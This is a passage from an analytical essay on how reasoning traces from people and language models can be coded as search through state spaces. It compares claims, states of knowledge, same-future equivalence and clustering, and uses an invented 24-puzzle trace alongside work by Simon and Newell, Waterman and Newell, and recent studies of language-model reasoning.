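Many tasks have no agreed definition of a partial solution, but almost every line of a trace contains a claim. A coder can record a lemma as a claim without deciding what an incomplete proof looks like. This makes claims attractive for defining states. But "the state is what the reasoner has claimed" can mean either that each claim is a state or that the whole set of claims so far is one.

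### Why a single claim isn't enough

If each claim is a state, the state at the end of line 9 in the invented trace is "13 − 9 = 4". This fails the textbook criterion for a state because it leaves out the 6 from line 5, which the solver is about to multiply by 4. The solver makes the same claim in line 2, so it would be in the same state there, even though all three failed attempts are still to come.

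A step usually needs several earlier claims. Line 10 combines the 6 from line 5, the fact in line 7 that 6 × 4 is 24, and the 4 from line 9. If we draw an arrow to each line from the earlier lines it needs, we get a graph of support.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had language models draw such arrows. They define the premises of a step sᵢ as a set Pᵢ of earlier steps. Let F(sᵢ | P) be 1 if a checker can verify sᵢ from the steps in P, and 0 if not. The set must meet two conditions:

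- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, so the premises are enough;
- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ, so the checker can't do without any of them.

This doesn't always pick out a single set. Lines 2 and 9 contain the same claim, so lines 2, 5 and 7 would support line 10 just as well as lines 5, 7 and 9. The set also depends on the checker. A checker that can work out (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) in one step needs only the question.

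To build a test set, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solve problems from four mathematics collections. They kept some correct and some incorrect solutions, and created more incorrect ones by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions. A stronger model, o1-preview, then marked the premises of each step. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with o1-preview's choice of premises in 4 of them, usually because it had marked too many.

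Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of finding premises. In one, a model sees the solution up to a given step and lists all of that step's premises together. In the other, it judges each earlier step separately, which takes more calls and produces more false arrows because the model often marks a premise of a premise as a direct one. When listing premises together, the three best models found 89% to 98% of those that o1-preview had marked, depending on the model and collection. Of the premises they listed, 69% to 86% were right. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about the first figure, since an unnecessary premise doesn't stop anyone from checking a step. The second figure matters as much to someone who wants to know what a step rests on, since it means that 14% to 31% of the arrows shouldn't be there.

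The two meanings are easy to confuse. Mukherjee and colleagues' formula for the probability of a solution makes each step depend only on the question and the previous step, as though single claims were states. This is presumably shorthand, because their method is meant to find premises from further back.

### Graphs of support and search trees

The arrows in a graph of support and a search tree mean different things, though the two can look alike. When several arrows meet at a claim in a graph of support, the claim needs all of those premises together, while several arrows leaving a state in a search tree are alternative operations the solver tried. Removing one of the premises of line 10 therefore leaves the answer without its support, but cutting one branch off a search tree doesn't change the others.

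A reader could easily confuse the search tree with the graph of support. Lines 3 and 4 both start from the numbers 4, 4 and 10, which line 2 produced, so either graph would have two arrows leading out of line 2. In the search tree, the arrows mean that lines 3 and 4 are alternative attempts, but in the graph of support they mean only that the solver used line 2 twice, which would also be true if lines 3 and 4 were two halves of one proof.

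The failures also disappear if we follow the arrows of support backward from the answer. From line 10 we reach the question and lines 5, 7 and 9, but never lines 3, 4 or 6. The lines we reach justify the answer, but a solver who had copied the answer from a book could have written the same justification. A graph of support is therefore not evidence of search, however many forks it has.

### States of knowledge

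In the other meaning, the state is the whole set of claims. This is close to the original meaning in the psychology of problem solving. Simon and Newell define a node in a problem space as what the solver knows about the problem at a particular moment, where "knows" means the solver can retrieve the information in a fraction of a second. The search ends when the solver's knowledge includes the solution.

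Their main example is a sum in which letters stand for digits:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

Each letter is a different digit, and the solver starts with the hint that D = 5. With the columns numbered from the right, the first steps go like this:

1. Column 1 is D + D = T. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T is 0 and a 1 carries into column 2.
2. Column 2 is L + L, plus the carried 1, and gives R. Twice any number is even, so R is odd.
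3. Column 5 is O + E, and gives O again. So E is either 0, with nothing carried in, or 9, with a 1 carried in. T is already 0, so E is 9, and a 1 carries into column 6.
4. Column 6 is 5 + G + 1 = R. Since R is odd, G must be 1 or 3, which makes R either 7 or 9. E is already 9, so R is 7 and G is 1.

After step 1, the solver knows that D = 5, that T = 0 and that a 1 carries into column 2. Simon and Newell give exactly this as the second state of knowledge. Step 2 adds that R is odd, which step 4 depends on. Step 2 assigns no new digits, so a coder who tracked only the assigned digits would miss this step.

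The article isn't entirely consistent about this. Simon and Newell put the size of the space at 9! = 362,880, the number of ways to assign the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters. That counts only complete assignments, right or wrong, and so excludes partial knowledge such as "R is odd". They estimate that testing assignments one by one, at five a minute, would take a month or more, while many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. They also estimate that people pass through about ten states of knowledge a minute, so a ten-minute solution would contain around a hundred.

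### The Problem Behavior Graph

In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) write such states in a small formal language. (EQ D 5) means that the solver knows D is 5, and (ODD R) means that the solver knows R is odd. Other expressions record that a value is even, greater or smaller than some digit, or only possible. (AEQ L 3) means that the solver has assumed L is 3, not worked it out. A state is a conjunction of these expressions, so the state after step 2 is (EQ D 5), (EQ T 0), (EQ C2 1) and (ODD R), where C2 is the carry into column 2.

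Four operators produce new knowledge: working on a column, assigning a value, generating the possible values of a letter or carry, and testing whether a letter can have a given digit. Each operator changes only a small part of the state. Every new expression has to come from applying an operator to something the solver already knew, a constraint that a bare list of claims doesn't give the coder.

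Waterman and Newell record the solver's path in a Problem Behavior Graph, whose nodes are states of knowledge and whose branches are applications of operators. Time runs from left to right, and when the solver goes back to an earlier state, the graph continues on a new row below. Each visit to a state gets its own node, so the graph can have more nodes than distinct states.

At the start of one real session, the subject, thinking aloud, works out that T is 0 with a 1 to carry, then that R has to be odd. He then explains that two equal numbers add up to an even number and the carried 1 makes it odd. Waterman and Newell code this explanation as a return to the state before column 2, followed by a second application of the same operator, so the graph has two nodes at which the subject learns that R is odd. But he may not have gone back, since someone can give the reason for a conclusion without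 having stopped believing it. We could instead leave him in the same state and code the explanation as a step that adds nothing to it.

### What PAS-I automated

Waterman and Newell wrote a program, PAS-I, that draws the graph from a transcript. It has four stages:

- A grammar of keywords turns each short segment of speech into expressions, so that "each D is 5" becomes (EQ D 5).
- A second set of rules combines expressions from neighbouring segments. If the subject says that G is 1 and then mentions a 2, the program infers that G must be 1 or 2.
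- A third stage fills in what the subject left unsaid, such as which letter "it" refers to, or which operator produced a result.
- The last stage adds each operator and its result to the graph.

The third stage assumes that everything the subject knows has a source. If the subject announces that R is 7 without explaining it, the program looks for operators that could have produced this. In one invented example, the candidates are working on column 6 with D = 5, G = 2 and no carry (5 + 2 = 7), and working on column 2 with L = 3 and a carried 1 (3 + 3 + 1 = 7). The program then traces those inputs back to their sources and chooses the explanation that best fits what the subject already knew.

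The resulting tree mixes both relations. Inputs to the same explanation belong together, and different explanations are alternatives. These alternatives are the program's guesses about the subject, so they aren't evidence that the subject considered more than one way of getting 7.

People still did a good deal of the work. They transcribed the recordings, divided the text into segments and supplied both the grammar and the list of possible expressions and operators. Waterman and Newell guessed that simple rules could segment this subject's transcript about 75% correctly, but they hadn't built that step. Nor did PAS-I explain why a subject chose one operator over another. Kowalski and VanLehn, in *Cirrus*, later noted that the system produced a trace of the transcript but no abstract model of the subject. (A successor, which Waterman and Newell, in *PAS-II*, describe, wasn't tied to one type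 of task and let the analyst interact with it.)

It's hard to tell how well PAS-I worked, because the paper gives no overall accuracy. Waterman and Newell list utterances its grammar couldn't handle, including a remark that it doesn't matter what the L's are equal to and the question "I'm only two numbers short, aren't I?" Both are about the state of the solution rather than the value of any one letter, and reasoning traces contain many such remarks. Waterman and Newell also hadn't looked into whether the same transcript could have several adequate descriptions, or how to choose between them.

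### The example coded by its claims

If we count only the equations in the invented trace as knowledge, there are eleven, but two are repeats. Line 9 repeats the subtraction in line 2, and line 11 repeats the multiplication in line 7. The number of different equations is 1 after line 2, then 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 after lines 3 to 7, and it stays at 9 for the rest of the trace.

The solver therefore learns no new equation after line 7, even though in the coding by remaining numbers, line 9 is the move from {6, 9, 13} to {4, 6} that makes the answer possible. By the end of line 7, the solver has written all the equations it needs, 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24, but the search continues because it hasn't put them together yet. What someone has claimed is different from what follows from it. A coder who counts everything that follows will often find that the solver "knew" the answer from the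 start, since a puzzle's rules and numbers already determine its solutions.

When Waterman and Newell simulate their subject, they also include expressions for goals, such as (GET R), in the state. With a similar expression here, line 8 would add the goal of making 4 from 9 and 13, and line 9 would meet it. Both lines would then change the state, although neither contributes an equation. As in VanLehn's analysis of the river puzzle, the analyst has to choose which expressions to allow, and that choice determines which lines appear to change the state.

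This coding also changes what it means to go back. Line 4 goes "back to 4, 4 and 10", but the solver now knows that multiplying the two 4s and adding 10 gives 26, which it didn't know when it left line 2. As long as the solver learns something from each failure and forgets nothing, it can never return to an earlier state of knowledge. This is as it should be, because a solver that went back without knowing what had failed would have no reason to try anything different.

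When the state is the set of equations claimed so far, the trace becomes a single chain of growing sets, with no branches or backtracking, much like the chain of prefixes. This chain is still more informative than the prefixes, because a line that adds no equation leaves the set unchanged. To recover the three returns, though, the coder has to add the remaining numbers to the state or record separately which attempt each claim belongs to.

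### Claims that the solver gives up

Claims can be removed from the state as well as added. In line 2, the solver claims both that 13 − 9 = 4 and that 4, 4 and 10 are left. The subtraction is always true, but the second claim is true only while the solver is pursuing that attempt, and line 5 replaces it with the claim that 6, 9 and 13 are left. A coder who only added claims would record the solver as believing both claims about which numbers are left.

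Other claims turn out to be wrong, or rest on a guess that fails. PAS-I handles these claims when it updates the graph. In an example Waterman and Newell made up, the solver guesses that L is 3, and column 2 then makes R equal to 7. The solver next recalls that G is 4 and that nothing carries into column 6, which makes R equal to 9. Since R can't be both, the program abandons the guess and every node added after it, then continues from the point before the guess with R = 9.

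The abandoned nodes include those where the solver recalled the value of G and the carry. Neither fact depended on the guess that L is 3. The program drops them because they came after the guess, which does no harm in this example because both facts were also given to the solver. In general, deciding what to drop requires a graph of which claims support which others. R = 7 should be dropped because it depended on the guess, but a lemma proved after the guess without using it should stay.

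Waterman and Newell describe abandoning these nodes as returning to an earlier state of knowledge. By Simon and Newell's definition, it usually isn't a return, because a person who has just seen L = 3 lead to a contradiction knows something new. PAS-I's language can express this knowledge as a letter not being equal to a digit, here that L is not equal to 3. The failure stays in the state only if the coder adds that expression when the nodes are abandoned.

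### What "available at once" could mean for a model

Simon and Newell's requirement that the solver can retrieve the information in a fraction of a second matters for people because their memory is limited. They put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven symbols, and the time needed to store one in long-term memory at five or ten seconds. A person can therefore say something early in a session and no longer have it in mind a minute later. These limits also affect which positions people return to in a search. Chess players usually explore one line of moves, return to the same base position and then explore another. A program could search more efficiently by comparing many positions and continuing from the best one, but Simon and Newell think people don't do this because they can't keep track of enough positions.

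PAS-I does not model these limits. It treats knowledge as available from the time it is produced until the solver abandons it. Waterman and Newell admit in a footnote that this should hold only for short-term memory, and that retrieving anything else should require a separate recall operator.

A language model that draws on its whole context has every earlier line in its input whenever it computes a token, so on a literal reading everything in the trace is available and the requirement excludes nothing. But a model can fail to use a line that is in its input. Kang and colleagues' models often wrote down a wrong plan after their own search had found a right one.

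Some further evidence comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who asked seven models to judge each step of a solution, first with the whole solution up to that step as context, and then with only the premises the model had picked out. Average accuracy was higher with the premises alone in 27 of 28 combinations of model and problem collection. For GPT-4o on grade-school problems, it rose from 69% to 80%. If everything in the context were equally available, removing the rest of the solution shouldn't have helped.

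However, the two methods differ in more than the amount of text. The second uses separate prompts for different kinds of error, and it uses a program instead of the model to find steps that are sound in themselves but rely on an earlier mistake. That accounts for some of the largest gains. For errors that arise in the step itself, GPT-4o improved only from 48% to 55% on grade-school solutions with wrong answers. The models also wrongly rejected more steps in correct solutions with the second method. And they were checking another model's finished solutions, which may not be much like using their own earlier lines while writing.

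We might replace "in a fraction of a second" with "without writing anything first". A claim would then be part of the model's current knowledge if the model could use it in the next step without restating it. To test whether 13 − 9 = 4 was available after line 8, we could stop the trace there, make the model answer immediately and measure how often it gave the right expression. Even this test wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might redo the subtraction instead of using line 2.

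Under this definition, line 9 could be an act of recall in Waterman and Newell's sense, which brings an old result back into use just before it is needed in line 10. It could equally be a fresh calculation that doesn't use line 2. The wording, "13 − 9 = 4", fits both readings. If the solver had written "as before, 13 − 9 = 4", we would have a reason to code it as recall.

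## When two passages are in the same state

Line 9 of the invented trace repeats the subtraction in line 2. Whether this returns the solver to an earlier state depends on what counts as a state. If each claim is a state, it does. If states are prefixes, it doesn't, because no prefix occurs twice. It also doesn't if states are the remaining numbers, which are 4, 4 and 10 after line 2 but 4 and 6 after line 9.

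A return is a second visit to a state, a loop is a path that leaves a state and comes back to it, and repeated work is doing the same thing twice in the same state. Counting any of these requires a rule for when two passages are in the same state.

### Situations with one agreed description

Some tasks come with a rule for deciding when two situations are the same state. In chess, a position consists of where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, which castling moves are still allowed and whether a pawn can be captured en passant. The rules define this because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. White can advance the queen's pawn and then the bishop's pawn, or the other way round, and if Black gives the same reply, both orders lead to the same position. A state space is called canonical when every situation in it has exactly one agreed description, as in chess.

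Even here the agreement is a convention, though chess players don't have to settle it again for every game. The position doesn't show how often it has occurred before, so a program predicting whether a player could claim a draw by repetition would also need the game's history.

Prose has no such convention. Line 2 reports a result, ending "which leaves 4, 4 and 10", while line 4 drops an attempt, beginning "Back to 4, 4 and 10". The analyst has to decide whether both lines put the solver in the same state. Two passages could share a state because the task is in the same configuration, because they mean the same thing, or because the same text is likely to follow them.

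Any rule the analyst chooses must be transitive. If A is in the same state as B, and B is in the same state as C, then A must be in the same state as C. Otherwise B would belong to two different states.

### The same task configuration

If the state is the collection of remaining numbers, the routes through {6, 9, 13} and {4, 4, 10} both lead to the same state, {4, 6}. Sharon notes that a program can detect duplicates among sequences of thoughts this way, provided it can recover the state from the text.

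However, one 4 in {4, 4, 10} is the original and the other is 13 − 9. Subtracting the original 4 from 10 leads to (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), and subtracting the other leads to (10 − (13 − 9)) × 4. A coder who identifies states by their numbers will count these as one solution, since both pass through {4, 6}, while a coder who identifies states by their expressions will count two, since they pass through different states.

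Neither choice is a mistake, but an analyst who uses expressions must also decide whether (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), which differ only in their order, are the same state. The puzzle's rules are strict, but they don't settle either decision.

### The same meaning

Comparing meanings works for any text, including essays and diagnoses. One method is mutual entailment, which treats two statements as having the same meaning if neither can be true without the other. Strict entailment is transitive, but it is too coarse for mathematics. A true equation is true under all circumstances, so 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24 entail each other, and all the correct arithmetic in the trace would count as one statement. A person or a language model judging entailment informally would distinguish these equations, but informal judgments aren't guaranteed to be transitive.

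Another way is to use embeddings. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings usually get similar lists, and the analyst treats two sentences as the same if the distance between their lists is below some threshold. Consider these three:

- "18 is too small."
- "18 is too small, so I'll try something else."
- "I'll try something else."

The middle sentence is close to each of the others, but the outer two have nothing in common, since one is a verdict on a number and the other is a decision about what to do. Suppose the middle sentence is 0.2 from each of the others, the outer two are 0.4 apart, and the threshold is 0.25. Then the middle sentence counts as the same as both outer sentences, but they don't count as the same as each other.

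A clustering program can sort such sentences into groups that don't overlap, but only by adding a rule. If it joins any sentences connected by a chain of close neighbours, all three end up in one state, and longer chains can join unrelated sentences. If it requires every pair in a group to be close, the middle sentence can go with only one of its neighbours, and the choice is arbitrary because the distances here are equal.

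Two passages can also match in meaning without leaving the task in the same configuration, and vice versa. "13 − 9 = 4" means the same in lines 2 and 9 but leaves different numbers each time. "13 − 9 = 4" and "10 − 4 = 6" mean different things, yet either can be the step that produces {4, 6}.

### The same future

The third rule depends only on what can follow a passage, not on what the passage is about. It comes from the theory of formal languages. Given a set of valid strings, such as the legal sequences of moves in a game, two prefixes u and v are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after each. This relation is transitive because it requires two sets of continuations to be equal.

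If two prefixes u and v have the same valid continuations, then ua and va also do, for any symbol a. This is because the valid continuations of ua are the valid continuations of u that begin with a, with that first a removed. The current group of equivalent prefixes and the next symbol therefore determine the next group, so the groups behave like states. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, if there are finitely many groups, the smallest machine that recognizes the valid strings has exactly one state for each group.

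The result depends on what counts as valid. In the running example, suppose a sequence of operations is valid if each operation is legal. Nothing can follow {26}, {18}, {28} or {24}, so these four merge and the eleven states become eight. But the solution is then in the same state as the failures, so no goal test could distinguish them. Suppose instead that a sequence is valid only if it ends in 24. The six states from which 24 cannot be reached merge into a single dead end, and the eleven states become six. The solver enters this dead end three times, in lines 3, 4 and 6, so the number of returns to an earlier state rises from three to five.

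A language model gives probabilities instead of a list of valid continuations, so the rule becomes:

u ~ v if and only if p(w | u) = p(w | v) for every continuation w.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, a theory of the structure in random processes, call the resulting groups causal states. Adding the same symbol a to two pasts u and v in the same group still leaves them in the same group, because p(w | ua) = p(aw | u) / p(a | u), and both terms on the right are the same for v. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states are the unique smallest set of states that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Causal states make the textbook criterion for a state exact, with the next token as the action.

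They also describe how to build the states by grouping the pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting these groups according to the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate why the next symbol isn't enough with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions can allow the same moves for a very long time before a column fills up in one of them. How far to look is a choice, and *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) points out that different lengths of past and future define a family of equivalence relations.

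### Why exact equality merges almost nothing

The same-future rule is too strict to be useful for real texts. Two passages that make the same point in different words will almost always lead to slightly different probabilities, if only because a model may later repeat its own wording. The rule puts them in different states even if those probabilities differ only in the sixth decimal place.

In a closely related result, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts give different last hidden states. The last hidden state is the list of numbers from which a model computes the probabilities for its next token. The proof assumes that the network is built from smooth functions and that training starts from random weights and runs for finitely many steps. In billions of comparisons on six language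 models, they found no two prompts with the same last hidden state.

The theorem is about hidden states, so it doesn't rule out two prompts having identical output probabilities. Rounding can also create collisions that the proof excludes. But two prompts are very unlikely to match exactly in every later probability, so in practice the same-future rule makes each prefix its own state, and no state ever recurs.

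Accepting probabilities that are nearly equal creates a problem, because "nearly equal" isn't transitive here either. Vafa and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the tokens to which a model gives a probability above a threshold, usually 1%, and comparing the resulting sets of continuations. Equality of sets is transitive, but the threshold creates a sharp boundary, so a token with a probability of 1.1% counts and one with 0.9% doesn't.

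Two tests check whether a model treats the same state of a task as the same. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the continuations the model allows differ in the right ways.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on approximately shortest routes and one on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, but on the compression test, where a perfect model scores 1, they scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The model trained on random walks was nearly perfect at telling different states apart, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to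 the same place alike.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in larger language models of the time, using puzzles about three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression. The eight models' compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 (the maximum given in the paper's text, 40%, doesn't match its results). So a model can solve a task without treating two descriptions of the same situation as equivalent. This is a reason not to assume that the task's states are also the model's.

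### States found by clustering

Some researchers let a program find the states. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had three small language models answer questions from mathematics, reading and common-sense datasets, and divided the answers at markers such as "Step 1:". They summarized each step's hidden states as 64 numbers and grouped the steps with k-means, a standard method. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres so that each item is as close as possible to its nearest centre. Yu and colleagues chose five groups and give no reason for that number.

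They then read the steps in each group and gave it a name, such as "problem framing" or "answer synthesis". These are roles in an argument, so two steps about different questions can share a state. However, the groups may not reflect roles at all. The 64 numbers for a step are computed from a running total over all the steps so far and by construction never decrease, so they may largely record how far into the answer the step comes. One model's five groups had average positions of 1.2, 1.6, 2.1, 3.1 and 6.5 on questions about social situations, and 1.2, 1.6, 2.1, 3.2 and 6.5 on grade-school mathematics. A trace coded this way would rarely return to an earlier state, whatever the solver was doing.

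In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) do find that traces return to earlier states. They treat each line of a trace as a step and average the hidden states of its tokens. Following an earlier paper's method, they again use k-means to sort the lines from all the problems in a dataset into groups, 200 by default. A cycle is a return to a group after visiting at least one other. Traces from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 had about five cycles each, clearly more than traces from the model it was built on. Cycles were more common on harder problems.

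Each group contains similar kinds of step, so these cycles need not be backtracking. One group contains multiplications, such as 10 × 30 = 300, another contains additions, and a third contains lines that begin with "Wait". A solver who multiplies, adds and multiplies again completes a cycle without abandoning anything. In the invented trace, lines 2 and 9 might well fall into the same group because both subtract 9 from 13, even though the remaining numbers differ.

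The number of cycles also depends on the number of groups. There are no cycles with a single group, because every repetition is immediate, or with a separate group for every line, because nothing repeats. The figure of five is for 200 groups. Longer traces also have more chances to revisit a group, which may explain part of the difference between the models.

Researchers who agree on the groups can still count revisits differently. Minegishi and colleagues count revisits to the group the solver revisits most. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) adopts their measures but counts revisits to the first group that repeats. For a trace that passes through groups A, B, A, C, B, D and B, the first method gives two revisits (to B) and the second gives one (to A).

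### One task, several spaces

The 109-player tennis tournament shows that a single task can have very different state spaces. Simon and Newell place the short solution in a space whose states are possible sequences of matches. Like the space of pairings, this space is far too large to search, but the solver only has to pick any sequence and count the players left after each match.

The number of states depends on which situations we treat as the same. If the state is the set of players still in the tournament, there are 2¹⁰⁹ − 1 states, or about 6.5 × 10³², and each match can lead to many different states. If we treat all situations with the same number of players left as one state, there are 109 states in a single line, and each match leads to the next one. This discards the information about who won, but we don't need it to answer the question.

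When a solver writes "each match removes one player, so 108", a reader must decide which space the sentence belongs to before judging whether the solver searched. The sentence could describe a path through 109 states in which every step is forced, or the end of a mostly unwritten search for a good way to represent the problem. Simon and Newell admit that they have only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people arrive at a representation.

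### Is there a fact about whether a trace is search?

A sceptic can use these examples to argue as follows:

1. Whether a trace branches depends on the state space the analyst chooses.
2. No general rule determines which space to choose.
3. So there is no fact about whether the trace is search.

The claim about branching is true, but it doesn't quite make the sceptic's case, because Newell and Simon's solution of a linear equation has no branches and they still count it as search. The sceptic would do better to claim that the states, the operators and the goal test all depend on the chosen space. The tournament supports that stronger claim.

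The different codings are compatible, however. Each assigns a state to every prefix, so the trace and the rule together determine the number of returns. If one analyst finds three returns among the remaining numbers and another finds none among the prefixes, both can be right, because they counted different things.

The claim that no general rule chooses the state space is less secure. The same-future rule is general, and Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that it has a unique result. But that result nearly always gives each prefix its own state, so a text never returns to an earlier state.

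Grouping prefixes by the final answer alone doesn't give us states. Under this rule, two prefixes are in the same group if each possible answer has the same probability after either one, which gives coarser groups. Imagine two prefixes that each narrow the answer down to the same two options, listed in opposite orders, with both options equally likely. They are in the same group, but adding "It's the first one" to both makes a different answer more likely for each. The group and the next sentence therefore don't determine the next group, whereas a causal state and the next sentence do determine the next causal state.

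So the sceptic is right that no general rule gives a useful space for every trace, but particular tasks still restrict the choice. Simon and Newell hold that the structure of the task environment determines which problem spaces are possible, and the 24 puzzle has few plausible ones. Whether some routes meet depends on whether states are defined by numbers or by expressions, but the invented trace has three returns under either definition.

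The argument is weakest in concluding that there is "no fact". A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, yet there is a fact about how fast it is moving relative to the ground. Likewise, it is a fact that the invented trace returns to an earlier state three times relative to the remaining numbers. The sceptic can fairly insist that "this trace backtracks three times" is incomplete until someone names the space.

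The sceptic could reply that such facts are too easy to find. If we define the state as the most recent word, a poem recitation is full of loops and branches, since the reciter returns to "the" every few lines and follows it with a different word each time. But the textbook criterion excludes this space, because we can't predict the next word from "the" alone. It also excludes groups of similar steps like those of Minegishi and colleagues, because knowing that a solver has just multiplied something doesn't tell us which numbers are available next.

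The criterion still allows the prefixes, the remaining numbers and suitably detailed states of knowledge. Among these, we can choose the space that best predicts what the model does. If a model at {4, 6} continues in much the same way whichever route it took, the remaining numbers describe it well. If its next move depends on which attempts have failed, we need the state of knowledge.

No state space can predict better than the prefix, which contains everything, so a fair comparison must also include size. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure size by the average number of bits needed to record the current state, which is about 2.3 for five equally common states and about 7.6 for 200. Their theorem identifies the smallest space that predicts perfectly. It doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for a smaller one, and analysts with different purposes could reasonably choose differently.

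Within those limits, how well a space fits a model is something we can discover, not something the analyst decides. Vafa and colleagues tested their taxi models with detours, replacing some of the turns a model chose with other legal turns. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 50% it produced essentially none. The model trained on random walks, which had scored much better on compression and distinction, still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. The intersections of Manhattan are thus a fairly good state space for the random-walk model and a poor one for the shortest-route model.

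## Which reasoning moves are operators

After choosing a state space, an analyst still has to decide which sentences move the solver through it. A sentence can apply an operator, but it can also describe the current state or a plan, express doubt, or check a result. Researchers have used the word "operator" for nearly all of these.

### Types and applications

An operator consists of a precondition, which determines the states it can be applied to, and a rule that gives the next state. For subtraction in the 24 puzzle, these are:

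- precondition: a and b are both among the remaining numbers;
- next state: remove a and b, and put a − b in their place.

This defines a type of operator. An application also specifies the numbers and the state. Lines 2 and 9 of the invented trace are different applications of the same type. Both subtract 9 from 13, but line 2 does so in {4, 9, 10, 13}, which gives {4, 4, 10}, and line 9 does so in {6, 9, 13}, which gives {4, 6}.

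The trace contains ten operator applications: five additions (one in line 3 and two each in lines 4 and 6), three subtractions (lines 2, 5 and 9) and two multiplications (lines 3 and 10). Line 10 shows three operations, but the solver has already done both subtractions, so only the multiplication is new.

Lines 1, 7, 8, 11 and 12 contain no applications, although lines 7 and 11 both multiply 6 by 4. At line 7, the solver has a 6 but no 4, and at line 11 only the 24 is left, so the precondition fails both times. The trace's eleven equations include lines 7 and 11 but not line 10, which has no equals sign. (Lines 11 and 12 check the answer, so they have more to do with the goal test than with the operators.)

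### Where to work and what to do there

VanLehn sets out a general search procedure in which Simon and Newell's two choices, which state to continue from and which operator to apply there, are separate steps. VanLehn says that to people, continuing from a state they have just produced feels like making progress, while choosing an older one feels like failing and backing up. He therefore divides the work between a proceed strategy, for choosing and applying operators, and a backup strategy, for keeping track of the old states and picking one when necessary.

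On this account, backtracking is a choice of node, not an operator. At "Back to 4, 4 and 10" in line 4, the solver resumes work at a state it had left. This step doesn't combine any numbers, and no arithmetic operation could turn {26} into {4, 4, 10}, because every operation leaves fewer numbers than before.

Returning to an earlier state requires operators in some puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player who wants to undo a move of the small disc has to move it back, which is an ordinary move with the usual precondition. VanLehn similarly points out that a player can write down an earlier position of a Rubik's cube but can't jump back to it, since the parts only turn in certain ways. Someone who solves these puzzles on paper can go back without making a move.

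An analyst could also turn backtracking into an operator by adding to the state a list of every position visited so far and a marker for the current one. "Go to position n" would then have a precondition, that n is on the list, and a definite result, that the marker moves to n. This is consistent, but it changes what a count of operators means. The trace would now have thirteen applications, made up of ten steps in the puzzle and three decisions about where to work.

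### Subgoals as moves

Lines 7 and 8 fit a strategy that VanLehn calls operator subgoaling. The solver chooses an operator without considering whether it can be applied. If the operator's precondition isn't met, meeting it becomes a new goal. In the invented trace, the solver wants to multiply 6 by 4, has no 4, and so sets out to make one from 9 and 13.

Cathy, the girl in VanLehn's river puzzle, does the same. After sending Medium and Small across, she wants to send Large, but realizes she can't because someone has to bring the boat back. VanLehn codes this as three steps, none of which moves anyone across the river: choosing to sail Large across, finding that the boat is on the wrong bank, and setting the goal of getting it back.

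Whether setting a subgoal is a move depends on whether the state includes goals. Suppose that it consists of the remaining numbers and the current goal. We can then define an operator as follows:

- precondition: the goal is to make g, a is one of the remaining numbers, and a × b = g for some b;
- next state: the numbers stay the same, and the new goal is to make b from the others and then multiply it by a.

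Lines 7 and 8 together apply this operator with g = 24, a = 6 and b = 4. Line 7 provides the multiplication and line 8 sets the new goal. If the state contains only the remaining numbers, these lines are part of choosing what to do next, and the first move after line 6 is the subtraction in line 9.

There is some evidence that people take such steps. Anderson quotes someone solving the Tower of Hanoi who names a disc that has to move, then a second disc that is in its way, then a third that is in the way of the second, and only then makes a move. He also cites an experiment in which the time people took to make a move correlated strongly with the number of subgoals they had to set first. A similar correlation between the length of a reasoning trace and its number of subgoals would prove little, because writing out a subgoal makes the text longer whether or not the subgoal affects what the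 model does.

### Steps that the coder supplies

Some steps never appear in the text. VanLehn prints Cathy's words next to a simulation of her reasoning, and some of the simulation's goals have no words beside them. For example, after Small brings the boat back, the simulation sets the goal of getting Large and Small across, which Cathy never mentions. VanLehn inferred this goal from the rules he had given the simulation, one of which is to get as many men across as possible.

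Even the steps Cathy does describe can be ambiguous. She uses "sail back" for trips in both directions, so her words alone don't show which way the boat is going. A coder who tracks the state can work out the direction from the precondition that the boat can only leave from the bank it's on.

This doesn't always give a unique answer. Suppose the invented trace had gone straight from the four original numbers to "this leaves 4 and 6". The solver could have subtracted 4 from 10 and 9 from 13, in either order, or kept the original 4 and made the 6 from the other three numbers (9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6). A cautious coder would add only what all the possible routes share, which here is that there were two operations. Without a rule like this, a coder could turn almost any text into a path through the space by inventing enough of the steps.

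### Labels for sentences

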